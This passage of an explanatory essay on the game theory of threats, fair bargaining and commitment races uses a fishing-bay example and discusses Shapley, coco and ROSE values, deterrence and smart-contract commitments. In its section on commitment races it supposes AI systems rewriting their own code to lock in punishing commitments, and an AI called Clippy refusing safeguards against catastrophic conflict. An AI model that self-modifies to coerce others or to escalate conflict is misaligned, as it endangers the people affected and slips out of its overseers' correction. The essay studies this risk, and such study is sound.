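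The same commenter thought that adding the penalty "seems to be pure blackmail", because it destroys value to push the other party towards one's own idea of fairness. Another pointed out that a harsher penalty gives others a stronger reason to accept the outcome one considers fair, but also destroys more value when they sincerely disagree. People can therefore still call the rule a threat, even though it was supposed to make that word unnecessary.

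Some loss may be unavoidable. Yudkowsky says he proposed the rule in response to a proof by Armstrong. The proof shows that if a bargaining solution always reaches an outcome that nobody can improve on without making someone else worse off, it sometimes gives someone a reason to lie about what they want. The rule allows some loss to avoid giving anyone a reason to lie. Ana and Ben could try to recover the lost 5 by each offering to move towards the middle, but Armstrong notes that blackmail is possible in that negotiation too.

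### Deriving a fair point from the game

If Ana and Ben could calculate the same fair point, they wouldn't need the lotteries. Yudkowsky's 2013 post assumes a "magical" definition of fairness and explains only how an agent should act on it, not how to calculate the fair point.

Defining a fair share as an equal split requires a common scale for Ana's and Ben's payoffs. Doubling every value in a person's utility function doesn't change the preferences it represents, so Ben could double every number in his column, and (5, 5) would become (5, 10). Money can provide a common scale, so suppose that the bay's payoffs are in dollars, that Ana and Ben care about each dollar equally, and that they can pay each other.

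Yudkowsky's usual example of a fair division is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. Suppose the members of a group join one at a time, and each receives whatever their arrival adds to what the group can earn. A member's Shapley value is the average of what they receive over all possible orders of arrival. In the ultimatum game, neither player can get anything alone, and together they can get $10. Whoever joins second adds all $10, so each receives $5 on average.

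In the bay, the result depends on what each of them could earn alone:

- *If the other person didn't exist, and either could fish the whole bay,* each would have 10 alone, and together they would still have 10. Whoever joins first adds 10 and the other adds nothing, so the Shapley value is (5, 5).
- *If the bay belongs to Ana,* she has 10 alone and Ben has 0. He never adds anything, so the value is (10, 0).
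- *If each counts only what they can guarantee against the other,* Ana has 5 alone and Ben has 0. Ana adds 5 when she joins first and 10 when she joins second, so the value is (7.5, 2.5).

The Shapley value therefore brings back the dispute over baselines. It is the only division that meets a particular set of conditions. Most of these seem natural, but a coherent agent could reject some. Nobody has shown that such an agent would accept a series of deals that guarantees it a loss, which is the usual way to show that preferences are irrational.

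The coco value, whose name is short for "cooperative-competitive", avoids having to choose what each party could earn alone. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, calculate it by splitting a game into two parts. If A and B are the players' payoffs, then

(A, B) = ((A − B)/2, (B − A)/2) + ((A + B)/2, (A + B)/2)

The first part is a contest in which one player's gain is the other's loss, and the second is a team game in which both receive the same payoff. A player's coco value is the best payoff in the team game plus the player's payoff in the contest when both play it as well as they can.

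In Kalai and Kalai's example, two hot-dog vendors choose between an airport with 80 customers and a beach with 200. The first vendor makes $3 per customer and the second makes $1. If they choose the same place, they share the customers equally. Acting independently, they both go to the beach and make $300 and $100. They would make the most together, $680, if the first took the beach and the second took the airport. The team game is therefore worth $340 to each. In the contest, the first vendor gains $100 and the second loses $100, so the coco value is ($440, $240). To reach it, the first vendor takes the beach, makes $600 and pays the second $160.

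The team game is worth 5 each to Ana and Ben, because their best total is 10. In the contest, Ana gets half of the difference between their payoffs. This is 5 if Ben stays out and 0 if he enters, because sharing and fighting both give them equal payoffs. Ben therefore enters, so the contest is worth 0 and the coco value is (5, 5).

Now suppose a fight would leave Ben with −6 instead of −2, while Ana still gets −2. Their best total is still 10. But if Ben enters and Ana fights, she now finishes 4 ahead of him, so the contest is worth 2 to her and −2 to him. The coco value becomes (7, 3). Ana receives 2 more only because she can hurt Ben more. She catches no more fish than before, and a fight is just as bad for her. If a fight left Ben with −12, she would receive all 10 under the coco value.

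### Fairness and the power to harm

This is a general feature of the coco value. In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, Diffractor, a writer on LessWrong, gives the example of someone who acquires a way to harm another person and doesn't care whether they use it. If the victim would pay $1,000 to avoid the harm, the coco value gives the first person an extra $500. Everyone then has a reason to invent worse ways to hurt others, even if nobody ever uses them. An agent that used the coco value as its fair point would consider these payments fair, so under the third test, demanding them would not be a threat.

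The coco value has good support, however. *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2013) shows that, for two players who can pay each other, it matches the result of all the major solutions in which players choose what they would do if bargaining failed, including those of Nash and Selten. The paper also shows that the coco value is the only solution that satisfies a short list of axioms.

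Diffractor traces the problem to one of these axioms, which holds that having more options can never leave a player worse off. In Chicken, a driver whose car came without a steering wheel can't swerve, so any sensible opponent will get out of the way. If the driver then acquired a steering wheel, the opponent could reasonably start demanding that they take turns, and wouldn't have to keep giving way just because the driver refused to use it.

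Diffractor first suggests changing what happens if bargaining fails. Under the coco value, each side falls back on a plan chosen partly to hurt the other. Diffractor would require the fallback to be an equilibrium, in which each side does what is best for itself given the other's plan, and would then divide any remaining gains equally. This doesn't settle the dispute in the bay. Ben entering and Ana sharing is an equilibrium, with payoffs of (5, 5), but so is Ben staying out because Ana would fight, with payoffs of (10, 0). Neither leaves any further gains to divide. Diffractor acknowledges that there will usually be many possible fallbacks and no obvious way to choose between them.

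A reply to Diffractor defends the coco value on updateless grounds. An agent that chooses its whole policy in advance can decide to go straight in Chicken if bargaining fails, and it may do better with that policy. The agent would then really carry out the harsh fallback. The same reasoning leads Ana to fight after Ben has entered.

Diffractor later proposed the ROSE value, which stands for "random-order surplus extraction". With two players, one can think of it as tossing a coin to decide who moves first. The player who moves first assumes that the other will make their best reply, and can pay them just enough to choose an action with a higher combined payoff instead. The player who moves second keeps any gains that remain. The ROSE value is the average of the results from the two orders.

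In the bay, if Ana moves first, she commits to fighting and Ben's best reply is to stay out, which gives (10, 0). If Ben moves first, he enters and Ana's best reply is to share, which gives (5, 5). The average of the two outcomes is (7.5, 2.5). One way to reach this is for Ben to fish in the bay and give Ana half of his catch.

| Fair point | If a fight leaves Ben with −2 | If a fight leaves Ben with −6 |
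|---|---|---|
| Shapley value, if either could fish the whole bay alone | (5, 5) | (5, 5) |
| Shapley value, using what each can guarantee | (7.5, 2.5) | (7.5, 2.5) |
| Coco value | (5, 5) | (7, 3) |
| ROSE value | (7.5, 2.5) | (7.5, 2.5) |

Making the fight worse for Ben doesn't change the ROSE value, because he would stay out in either case and get 0. Diffractor proved more generally that the ROSE value stays the same if every player is given buttons that destroy other players' utility, however powerful the buttons are. Players can press these buttons alongside any move without losing any utility themselves. Pressing one lowers the total payoff by as much as it lowers the victim's, so its owner can't extract any more by doing so.

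But some threats do affect the ROSE value. If Ana were unable to fight, the ROSE value would be (5, 5), so her ability to fight gains her 2.5. Unlike the buttons, her penalty applies only if Ben enters, which gives him a reason to stay out. Diffractor describes the ROSE value as resistant to threats rather than immune to them, because the result about buttons covers only one class of threats and conditional threats can still work. So if someone suspects that Ana is making a conditional threat, they can't use the ROSE value to find out what she would be owed without the threat.

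Ana's original policy of always fighting is a threat under every fair point in the table, because it would bring her 10. It is a deterrent only if the bay is already hers.

### The merchant and the highwayman

The payoffs of the ultimatum game also fit a robbery, although the debate over the Shapley value usually assumes that two people are creating something together. Suppose a merchant is taking silks worth $10 to market, and a highwayman will burn them unless he gets a cut. If they agree on a cut, they divide the $10, and if they don't, both get nothing. If an equal split is the standard of fairness, the highwayman can demand $5 without making a threat, and a merchant who refuses to pay is claiming more than his fair share.

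Almost everyone would say that the highwayman deserves nothing. The Shapley value also gives him nothing if the merchant can sell the silks alone, because the highwayman then adds nothing to the total. But if the calculation uses what the merchant can earn while the highwayman stands in the road with a torch, the merchant can earn nothing without his consent, and each gets $5. The payoffs alone don't distinguish a toll from a robbery. A medieval customs official who demanded a cut might face the same payoffs, and more people would think him entitled to something.

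The rule of probabilistic refusal still limits what the highwayman can gain. Suppose the merchant thinks the fair split is $10 to $0 and the highwayman sincerely thinks it is $5 each. If burning the silks costs the highwayman nothing, the merchant refuses every time. The highwayman thinks the merchant is trying to take $5 too much, so he burns them with a probability just over 1/2. The merchant expects about $5 and the highwayman gets nothing, as in Ana and Ben's case.

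Highwaymen therefore have no reason to adopt an inflated view of what they are owed. But the merchant still loses half of the silks on average, which is as much as paying the $5 would cost. The rule protects the merchant mainly by deterring highwaymen who only want money. A highwayman who truly believes he has a right to half can still cause this full loss.

### Voters who withhold support

*Game Theory Of Michigan Muslims*, a 2024 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, discusses a group of Muslims in Michigan who backed Donald Trump in that year's US presidential election. They did so because they were angry about the Biden administration's support for Israel. They knew Trump supported Israel even more, but they worried that if they always voted for Democrats, the party would have no reason to listen to them.

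The post first considers a lottery in which the voters could support Kamala Harris with 2/3 probability and Trump with 1/3, and tell Harris that they would all support her if she changed her policy. One objection is that this gives away most of their influence, since it is equivalent to a group a third of the size threatening to vote for Trump.

Yudkowsky, who was consulted for the post, compared the case to the ultimatum game. Harris, as the proposer, can offer the group policies it wants, but these will lose her votes elsewhere. Yudkowsky tentatively suggested that a fair offer would lose her half as many votes elsewhere as the group would bring her. If she offered less, the group could vote for her with a lower probability, so that she gained perhaps twice as many votes from it as her offer had lost her.

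Suppose the group has 100,000 votes. If Harris makes a fair offer, she wins all of them but loses 50,000 other votes, for a net gain of 50,000. If she makes a smaller offer that loses her only 20,000 other votes, Yudkowsky suggests that about 40,000 members of the group vote for her, for a net gain of 20,000. This is harsher than the lottery rule requires. She would need 70,000 of the group's votes to gain as much as she would from the fair offer, so the group could give her just under 70,000 and she would still do better by making the fair offer.

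So far the group is only withholding votes. Yudkowsky thought that voting for Trump looked like a threat, because it would hurt the group as well as Harris, and the group would have no reason to do it if she would not respond. Members who wanted to prove that they would turn out could pair up, one voting for Harris and the other for Trump, so that their votes cancelled out. Yudkowsky added that his idea of a threat was not theoretically solid.

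The two tactics can have the same effect. A supporter who stays at home reduces Harris's lead by one vote, and a supporter who switches to Trump reduces it by two, so 50,000 people who switch reduce it as much as 100,000 who stay at home. A rule based only on how much Harris can expect to gain would fail to distinguish these cases.

Yudkowsky agreed about the effects but not about how an agent should respond to them. In his example, someone who values their life at $1 billion stands to gain $1 million from buying an artwork. A 10% chance that the seller refuses costs the buyer $100,000 on average, and so does a 0.01% chance that the seller shoots them. But the buyer is glad to have met a seller who might refuse, and would rather never have met one who might shoot. An agent therefore benefits from being able to respond to offers of trade, while being able to respond to threats only attracts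 people who make threats.

This distinction depends on a baseline, and one commenter doubted that it separates abstaining from voting for Trump. If the group had never organised, most of its members would presumably have voted for Harris, because they preferred her to Trump. Compared with that baseline, abstaining also hurts both sides to influence her. The commenter thought the same was true of a responder who rejects an unfair split with some probability. If Harris accepts this argument, she will see the group's lottery as a threat, and her policy may be to make no concessions to it.

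## Two updateless agents, each treating the other as the one who threatens

If Harris refuses to concede anything to the Michigan group, and the group refuses to support a candidate who concedes nothing, each side can say it is only resisting a threat. Ana and Ben can end up in the same position, and their game is small enough to show which beliefs lead them there.

### The game as a choice of policies

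In the earlier calculations, one party could predict the other. Now suppose that Ana and Ben each choose a policy without knowing the other's. Ana can either fight or share if Ben enters. Ben can enter whatever Ana's policy is, or enter only if she would share. Ana's payoff comes first in each pair.

| | Ben enters only if Ana would share | Ben enters regardless |
|---|---|---|
| Ana fights | (10, 0) | (−2, −2) |
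| Ana shares | (5, 5) | (5, 5) |

The only Nash equilibria are the combination that gives (10, 0) and the one in which Ben enters regardless and Ana shares. If Ana shares but Ben would have stayed away had she chosen to fight, she could do better by switching to fighting. If they fight, either could do better by giving way.

Entering regardless looks like a poor policy for Ben in this table. If Ana shares, he gets 5 under either policy. If she fights, he gets −2 by entering regardless and 0 under the other policy. So he has a reason to enter regardless only if his policy might affect hers.

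A party has a *dependent policy* if it chooses that policy based on the other party's policy, and an *independent policy* if it does not. Ben has a dependent policy if he enters only if Ana would share. Ana would have one if she worked out Ben's policy and made her best reply, which is to share if Ben would enter whatever her policy is, and to fight otherwise.

### When each of them commits

Ana commits to fighting when she thinks the chance that Ben enters regardless is below 5/12 (about 42%), the threshold calculated at the start.

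Let d be the probability Ben assigns to Ana's policy depending on his, and suppose that an Ana with an independent policy fights. If Ben enters regardless, he gets 5 from a dependent Ana and −2 from an independent one, for an average of 7d − 2. If he enters only when Ana would share, he gets 0 either way, because a dependent Ana would also commit to fighting to keep him out. He therefore commits to entering regardless when d is above 2/7, or about 29%. If an independent Ana might also share, the threshold is lower, because both policies give him 5 against an Ana who shares.

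The two thresholds have the same form. If a party gains g by committing against a dependent policy and loses l by committing against an independent one, it should commit when the chance that the other's policy is dependent exceeds

l / (g + l)

Ana and Ben both stand to gain 5, but Ana risks losing 7 and Ben only 2. So Ana has to be 58% sure that Ben's policy depends on hers, while Ben has to be only 29% sure that her policy depends on his.

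Both can easily pass. Suppose Ana thinks there is a 25% chance that Ben enters regardless, so she expects 7 from committing to fight. Ben thinks there is a 50% chance that Ana's policy depends on his, so he expects 1.5 from committing to enter regardless. Both commit, Ben enters, Ana fights, and each gets −2.

Neither Ana nor Ben has miscalculated, and their beliefs may even be accurate. Suppose a quarter of the newcomers on this coast enter regardless, and half of the established fishers adapt to whoever they meet while the other half fight. If newcomers and established fishers meet at random, one pair in eight ends up fighting, and Ana and Ben happen to be one of those pairs.

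Ana thinks Ben is trying to take half of her living by making it painful to defend, and Ben thinks Ana is trying to keep him off the water by promising to hurt them both. Under the first test, both are right that the other is making a threat. Under the other two, each is right by their own baseline or fair point.

Ana could try to avoid the fight by adding an exception to her policy for newcomers who would have entered regardless. This seems better against the newcomers just described, since she would get 10 from three quarters of them and 5 from the rest, an average of 8.75 instead of 7. But the exception makes her policy depend on theirs, and newcomers who can predict this have a reason to start entering regardless. If a proportion x of them would do so, she gets 10 − 5x, which is less than 7 once x is above 60%. Ben could exploit the exception in this way, so Ana has to guess how many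 newcomers would.

### Commitment races

*The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes what happens when agents like these enter a *commitment race*, in which each party gains by committing before it has taken account of the other's commitment. Kokotajlo focuses on "consequentialists", by which he means agents that look only at the expected consequences of their actions and don't care how their options came about. He calls them bullies because they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating, and cowards because they give in to credible threats unless they have enough of a reputation to protect. When two of them meet, the one who commits first can largely control what the other does, just as the first driver to throw out the steering wheel wins in Chicken.

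Which agent commits "first" depends on how much each has learned about the other by the time it commits, not on the date. Each learns about the other gradually while making choices of its own. Suppose Ana settles her policy in March and Ben settles his in June, neither having considered the other's. Neither was responding to the other, so despite the three months between their decisions, they are like two drivers who throw out their steering wheels at the same moment.

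This gives an agent a reason to stop thinking early. The longer Ana thinks about Ben, the more likely she is to find out that he enters regardless, and if she is a coward in Kokotajlo's sense, she will then share. If she commits before finding out, Ben may be the one who has to adapt. Kokotajlo adds that becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once, so agents have an incentive to do that early too. Each agent does better by committing while it still knows little, even though the group would do better if they all first learned more about the world and each other.

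In Kokotajlo's main example, two AIs think about game theory for a while and then alter themselves, purely for protection, to resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies them. One might define bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two parties' gains. The other might use the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have gained. When they meet many years later, their commitments lock them into all-out war.

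Kokotajlo argues that the pressure to commit early may act on agents before they are wise enough to see this coming and make a more sensible commitment. He does not claim that disaster is likely, but he thinks AIs could make devastating commitments more easily than people can. When a friend of his was a toddler, she used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. She couldn't bind herself to carry out the threat, but a program that can rewrite its own code might be able to.

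### The same reason on both sides

FDT seems to offer a way out of the race to commit first, which is never to give in to threats. If Ben follows this policy, threateners have nothing to gain by committing before he does. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, argues that this is true only of threateners who take Ben's policy into account.

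DiGiovanni considers the proposal that everyone should commit to a fair demand and refuse unfair ones in proportion to how unfair they are. If everyone did this with the same idea of fairness, nobody would fight. There would also be no fight if the other party simply made its best reply, since it would no longer gain from an unfair demand. But an agent that adopts the proposal isn't making a best reply itself. It follows a policy where "you aren't choosing your policy as a function of theirs", because doing so would leave you open to exploitation. The other party can reason the same way and ignore your policy too.

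In the bay, a friend might tell Ben that Ana has committed to fighting, so he should make only demands compatible with that. Another friend could give Ana the same advice about Ben. Any reason for a target to ignore the committer's policy is also a reason for the committer to ignore the target's.

Ana and Ben fight because Ana isn't sure that Ben's reasoning matches hers, and may reasonably think that he is one of the many people who adapt. If she were sure that it matched, she would expect a fight and share instead. DiGiovanni is not saying that agents should assume that others will reason as they do.

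Two updateless agents are therefore more or less back to playing Chicken without seeing each other's moves. Each avoids making its action depend on the other's demands, because that would weaken its bargaining position. Each then has more reason to dare the more it expects the other to swerve. They base these expectations on their *priors*, the beliefs they had before learning about each other, which may differ, as Ana's 25% and Ben's 50% do.

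An updateless agent doesn't have to avoid information. Yudkowsky has argued that such an agent simply reacts to news as its past self would have wanted. Ana can safely learn everything about Ben's policy, but she still has to decide from her prior whether her action should depend on what she learns. If it does, she avoids some fights but encourages some people to exploit her. Given her other beliefs, these effects balance at the 60% calculated above, and an agent with different beliefs would have a different threshold.

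Some bad commitments are easier to fix. Suppose Ana commits to fighting only because it never occurred to her that Ben could fish in the bay and give her half of his catch. DiGiovanni accepts that an "open-minded" updateless agent could correct this by doing what a wiser version of its past self would have committed to. But the wiser version might also have chosen to ignore Ben's policy, in which case the agent would have nothing to correct.

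### Agreeing on where to go

Both sides lose by fighting, and people often cite this as a reason to expect smart agents to avoid these fights. DiGiovanni replies that a choice can be the best one available given what an agent knows at the time and still turn out badly for everyone. Ana's commitment was worth an average of 7 to her when she made it, and that average already included the fight.

He also distinguishes *collective action problems* from *bargaining problems*. In the usual prisoner's dilemma, both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection and only need a way to reach it. Programs that can read each other can reach it if each cooperates on condition that the other does. Ana and Ben have a bargaining problem because (10, 0) and (5, 5) both avoid waste, and they disagree about which to aim for. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, because if the players in a prisoner's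 dilemma can toss a coin together, one of them might insist on a biased coin, which would give them something to bargain over too.

Greater intelligence helps with the first kind of problem more reliably than with the second. Critics of the optimistic view compare this to Go, where a program that improves gets better at beating human players but no better at beating a copy of itself. Smarter versions of Ana and Ben would know more ways to reach an agreement but also more ways to get a slightly larger share of the fish.

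One side may even refuse to use Yudkowsky's lists of successively worse bargains, which would prevent the worst fights if both sides used them. DiGiovanni imagines an AI called Clippy that is very confident that another AI, called Friendly, will back down without a fight, and that wouldn't mind a fight much anyway. If Clippy agrees to use the lists, Friendly will know that they will avoid the worst fights, and may demand more. So Clippy declines. Friendly could promise not to raise its demand, but Clippy would need evidence of what Friendly would have demanded if Clippy had declined, and such evidence is hard to provide.

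### What might break the symmetry

The argument shows that both parties have the same kind of reason to commit, but the reasons may not be equally strong. Several considerations favour the party resisting the threat. Targets can cooperate. If a hundred fishers along the coast agree to ignore anyone who tries to drive them out, a person in Ana's position will lower her estimate of how many will adapt, and she gives up once it falls below 58%. Someone who makes extreme demands of everybody also gets into many fights. DiGiovanni therefore expects hawkish demands to be unusual, since a wider range of agents will accept fair ones. He notes that evolution tends to favour agents who like symmetrical kinds of fairness, and thinks that smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict overall. But he objects to treating this as assured, because an agent with unusual values might consider the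 risk worth taking.

Other considerations favour the party making the threat, especially when it would lose little by carrying it out. In mechanical blackmail, the threshold given by the formula is almost the same for both sides. Committing to start her program regardless gains the blackmailer $1,000 if the agent's policy depends on hers and loses her $1,000,000 if it doesn't, so she has to be 99.9% sure that it does. Committing to refuse saves the agent $1,000 if the blackmailer's policy depends on the agent's and loses it a further $999,000 if it doesn't, so the agent also has to be 99.9% sure. If exposure would cost the blackmailer only $10, she would need to be just 1% sure, while the agent would still need to be 99.9% sure.

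This advantage doesn't always belong to the party that people would call the threatener. In the bay example, Ben has less to lose from a fight than Ana, so he can commit on weaker evidence, whichever of them is defending a fair share.

### Whether capable agents would converge

Yudkowsky thinks commitment races occur only between agents that act foolishly when they meet someone who appears committed. His rule of probabilistic refusal applies equally to demands made first, so it need not matter when an agent learns of a commitment. He developed a forerunner of FDT because he doubted that two perfectly rational agents must defect in a prisoner's dilemma, and he recommends the same suspicion here. He especially doubts any argument in which the agent with less computing power ends up doing better.

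DiGiovanni replies that the prisoner's dilemma is mainly a collective action problem, so solving it is not much evidence that bargaining has a solution. He also quotes a related argument from Udell that a bot could win a race against Yudkowsky only by committing before it understood why commitments are valuable, and so would win by accident. Even if that is true, the bot would still be committed, and Yudkowsky would still have to deal with it.

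In the bay, Yudkowsky's reply gives Ben a policy that doesn't reward Ana for hurrying. Ana can adopt a similar policy and make it depend on his. She might fight more often the further the fair point Ben's policy protects is from her own. Ben's best reply would then be to change his fair point. Yudkowsky denies that smart agents would compete in this way to be one step more sophisticated than each other. He would refuse every offer below $9 from someone who tried it in the ultimatum game, and no further step would change his answer. His critics point out that he would go without the money too, and that a rule against rewarding such moves is itself an idea of fairness, which other agents may not share.

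The disagreement is largely about whether capable agents would converge on a single procedure. If they did, and knew it, Ana could reason that making a fair demand would ensure that Ben made one too. DiGiovanni accepts that very capable agents may converge on the best methods for many kinds of problems. But agents may have to make important bargains before they are that capable, particularly if they are racing to commit.

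Two agents who accept the same decision theory may still use different decision procedures. Ana and Ben could both accept UDT but describe the bay differently, notice different evidence about each other, and approximate the ideal calculation differently. Any of these differences could weaken the link between their decisions. Ben may even want to weaken it, because if he can decide independently of Ana and is confident that she will concede, he does better by demanding more.

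Another difficulty is that the best way to bargain depends on the other party, whereas a method of forecasting the weather that works for Ana will also work for Ben. If Ana has spent her life among newcomers who gave way, and Ben has spent his among fishers who made room, each has good evidence for a policy that will fail when they meet. More experience of the same kind would make both more confident. DiGiovanni thinks highly capable AIs could develop different ways of bargaining for the same reason.

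One commenter thought that this conflicted with another of DiGiovanni's claims, that CDT agents needn't do worse than LDT agents because they can commit to act as LDT agents would. The commenter argued that the bargaining problems would disappear if they all made that commitment. DiGiovanni answered that such commitments help when other people see them and respond. If Ben hasn't seen Ana's commitment before he makes his own, her commitment to a fair demand doesn't make his demand compatible with it.

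*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025, proposed another way for artificial superintelligence (ASI) to avoid these races. An agent could avoid being influenced by the other party's commitment by not simulating that party until it had made its own. Within days, the post's author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, but still thought the proposal might work in a more limited way, by keeping a small overlap between two commitments from escalating into disaster. If Ana and Ben both refused to simulate each other before committing, neither could influence the other, but they would have to choose from the policy table using only their priors.

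Yudkowsky agrees that there is a basic problem here that he doesn't know how to resolve. He describes his probabilistic refusals as an example of how a solution should behave, and doesn't claim to have derived them from first principles. Dai, who has thought about the problem on and off since 2009, is less sure that a good solution exists even in theory. He thinks agents might just race as cleverly as they can, or combine racing with trade and cooperation.

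### Commitments about other commitments

A reliable record of who committed first would settle the dispute in the bay, though not necessarily fairly. Landis and Schwartzbach (2023) study games with such a record in *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments*. In their model, players commit in a fixed order before the game begins. They make *absolute commitments*, which they can't revoke and which can depend on what the other players commit to. Landis and Schwartzbach have in mind smart contracts, programs that run on a blockchain outside their creators' control and that other people's programs can inspect.

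Their simplest example has two players, one holding a coin and the other able to trigger nuclear annihilation. Without commitments, the first player keeps the coin, because the second would never carry out the threat. If the second can commit to annihilation unless she receives the coin, the first gives it to her. Ana uses her commitment to fight in the same way.

The other side may be able to commit as well. New British prime ministers write secret letters telling submarine commanders what to do if a nuclear strike destroys the government. Landis and Schwartzbach imagine that the enemy will know what a letter says, and has already ordered its own submarines to attack if the letter calls for retaliation. Because of the enemy's commitment, a letter ordering retaliation would bring about the attack it was meant to prevent, while a letter forbidding it would leave Britain vulnerable. If Britain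 had been able to commit first, it could have declared that it would rule out retaliation if the enemy did the same, and would otherwise attack.

Ben can counter Ana's commitment by committing to enter regardless, but only if he commits first. Once she has committed, entering would get him −2, so he stays out.

A third party can also cancel a threat. Landis and Schwartzbach give an abstract example with three players, here called Ida, Jon and Kim. Ida moves first. If she goes left, Kim chooses between outcomes A and B. If she goes right, Jon chooses between C and D. The table ranks the outcomes for each player, with 4 as the best.

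| Outcome | Who chooses it | Ida | Jon | Kim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Kim, after Ida goes left | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| B | Kim, after Ida goes left | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| C | Jon, after Ida goes right | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| D | Jon, after Ida goes right | 4 | 2 | 1 |

Without commitments, Kim would choose B and Jon would choose C, so Ida would go right and they would get C. But Ida can do better by committing before Jon and announcing that she will go left unless he commits to D. Going left would lead to B, which is Jon's worst outcome, so he commits to D. D is Ida's best outcome and Kim's worst.

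Kim can prevent this by committing, before Ida and Jon do, to choosing A instead of B if Ida makes that threat. Jon would then refuse, because refusing would get him A, which he prefers to D. Ida would end up with A, which is worse for her than C, so she doesn't make the threat.

If Kim commits last, she can't help. By then Ida has made her threat and Jon has to decide how to respond. If he refused, Kim would have to choose between A and B, and she prefers B. Jon knows this, so he gives in. Landis and Schwartzbach prove more generally that if some players can change the outcome of a game by making commitments, giving one more player the last commitment never restores the original outcome.

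Kim's commitment protects the outcome the players would have reached without commitments. If that outcome is the baseline, Ida is making a threat and Kim is deterring her. Ana has already objected to this baseline for the bay. The order of commitments can't replace it, because the order determines only whose commitment prevails. Ana wins the bay by committing first, whether or not she has any right to it.

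In some games, such threats can't change the outcome. Landis and Schwartzbach compare two published escrow schemes, in which a program holds a buyer's money until the goods arrive. In one, a seller who doesn't mind harming the buyer can commit to withholding the goods unless the buyer promises to dispute their delivery. The buyer then makes a false complaint and loses a deposit. In the other, a dispute can go to an arbiter who sometimes makes mistakes, so a seller who provoked a false complaint would risk a penalty. No order of commitments changes that scheme's outcome. With two players who can see every move, one can quickly calculate whether a game has this property, but with more players the calculation is intractable in general.

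The model also depends on the players committing in an order they can't dispute. A blockchain can establish that order by recording when each contract appeared. Ana and Ben have only their predictions of each other, and each can treat their own policy as the earlier one by refusing to let it depend on the other's.

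## Deterrents that are read as threats, and ways to limit the damage

So far Ana and Ben have known what each outcome is worth to the other. In practice Ben may have to guess, and a wrong guess can start a fight that neither of them wants.

Suppose there are two sorts of established fisher on the coast. A *sincere* Ana can seize and sell Ben's nets, so fighting is worth 6 to her and sharing 5, and she would fight whatever Ben's policy was. An *opportunist* has the original payoffs, −2 for fighting and 5 for sharing, and commits to fighting only if she predicts that Ben would give way. Both make the same announcement. By the "anyway" test, the sincere Ana is warning Ben and the opportunist is threatening him.

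| | Ben's policy is to stay out | Ben's policy is to enter regardless |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere Ana | (10, 0) | She fights: (6, −2) |
| Opportunist | (10, 0) | She shares: (5, 5) |

Ben would enter only the opportunists' bays if he could tell opportunists from sincere Anas. He can't, so he needs one policy for both. He enters if he thinks more than 2/7 of the Anas are opportunists, the same threshold as for Anas whose policy depends on his.

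Suppose 60 out of 100 Anas are sincere. Ben expects 0.8 from entering, so he enters every bay and 60 fights follow. In each fight, Ana gets 6 instead of 10 and Ben gets −2 instead of 0. If he had known which Anas were sincere, he would have averaged 2 per bay. The opportunists lose nothing from his ignorance, because they would have shared anyway.

If 80 out of 100 were sincere, Ben would stay out everywhere, and each opportunist would get 10 instead of 5 because of the other fishers' reputation. So sincere Anas want to prove their motives, and opportunists want to copy whatever the sincere ones do.

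### Deterrence and the spiral

Political scientists have studied this sort of mistake between states for decades. In a 1976 book on misperception in international politics, Robert Jervis contrasted two accounts of how conflicts start.

In the *deterrence model*, the danger is that an aggressor will think its opponents are weak. *Shooting From the Hip* (Rathbun, Pomeroy and Kertzer, 2025) quotes Jervis's description of an aggressor that tests an opponent over something small and presses harder if the opponent retreats. A state may therefore have to stand firm over issues that hardly matter in themselves, because others will treat its behaviour as evidence of its resolve.

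In the *spiral model*, both sides mainly want to be safe, but each sees the other's preparations as hostile and responds with its own, which seem to confirm the other's fears. This happens because of the *security dilemma*, in which the steps a state takes to protect itself often make its neighbours less safe, whatever it intends. For example, a navy that can guard its own coast can usually also raid a neighbour's.

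The two models imply opposite policies for Ana. If Ben is probing for weakness, she should defend the whole bay. If he is entering because he thinks she is a bully, a bigger show of force may only convince him that he was right. Ana needs to know Ben's motive to choose between these policies, just as he needs to know hers.

People may also lean towards one of the models before they have looked at the evidence. Rathbun and colleagues found that American adults responded more aggressively to a foreign policy challenge when they had to decide quickly, and more cooperatively when they had to think first. In a separate survey, people who relied more on intuition were more likely to believe that a country must demonstrate resolve. The same association appeared in the language of American foreign policy documents from the Cold War. Rathbun and colleagues offer an evolutionary explanation, like the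 one given earlier for vengefulness. But quick, aggressive reactions are a poor guide to whether the other side is frightened or greedy.

Even in hindsight, researchers can disagree about whether a case involved deterrence and whether it worked. *Selection Effects and Deterrence* (Fearon 2002) describes a dispute over crises in which one state threatened to attack another and a third state promised to defend it. Paul Huth and Bruce Russett counted 58 such crises and judged that deterrence had worked in 34. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein used the same definition of deterrence but accepted only 10 of the cases, with at most two successes. They rejected most of the others because they found too little evidence that the challenger seriously meant to attack or that the defender seriously meant to fight.

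Fearon thinks the deeper problem is how a crisis comes about. If everyone knows that Ana will probably fight, only newcomers who badly want the bay will row into it. When she repeats her threat, she is telling them something they have already taken into account. Threats that states make after a challenge may therefore fail most often where they are most credible. If Ana concludes from such a failure that she looked weak, she may be applying the deterrence model to the wrong case.

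### What a costly signal can reveal

Since anyone can claim to have Ana's motive, she might try to prove it by accepting a loss. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways for a state to do this. It can *burn money*, which means taking a loss before any challenge, for instance by holding military exercises. Or it can *burn bridges*, which means arranging to take a loss only if it backs down when challenged.

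Burning money works if a defender who would fight is willing to burn more than one who wouldn't. This fails in the bay example, because an opportunist would burn at least as much as a sincere Ana would to convince Ben. Being believed is worth 5 to an opportunist, who gets 10 instead of 5, but only 4 to a sincere Ana, who gets 10 instead of 6.

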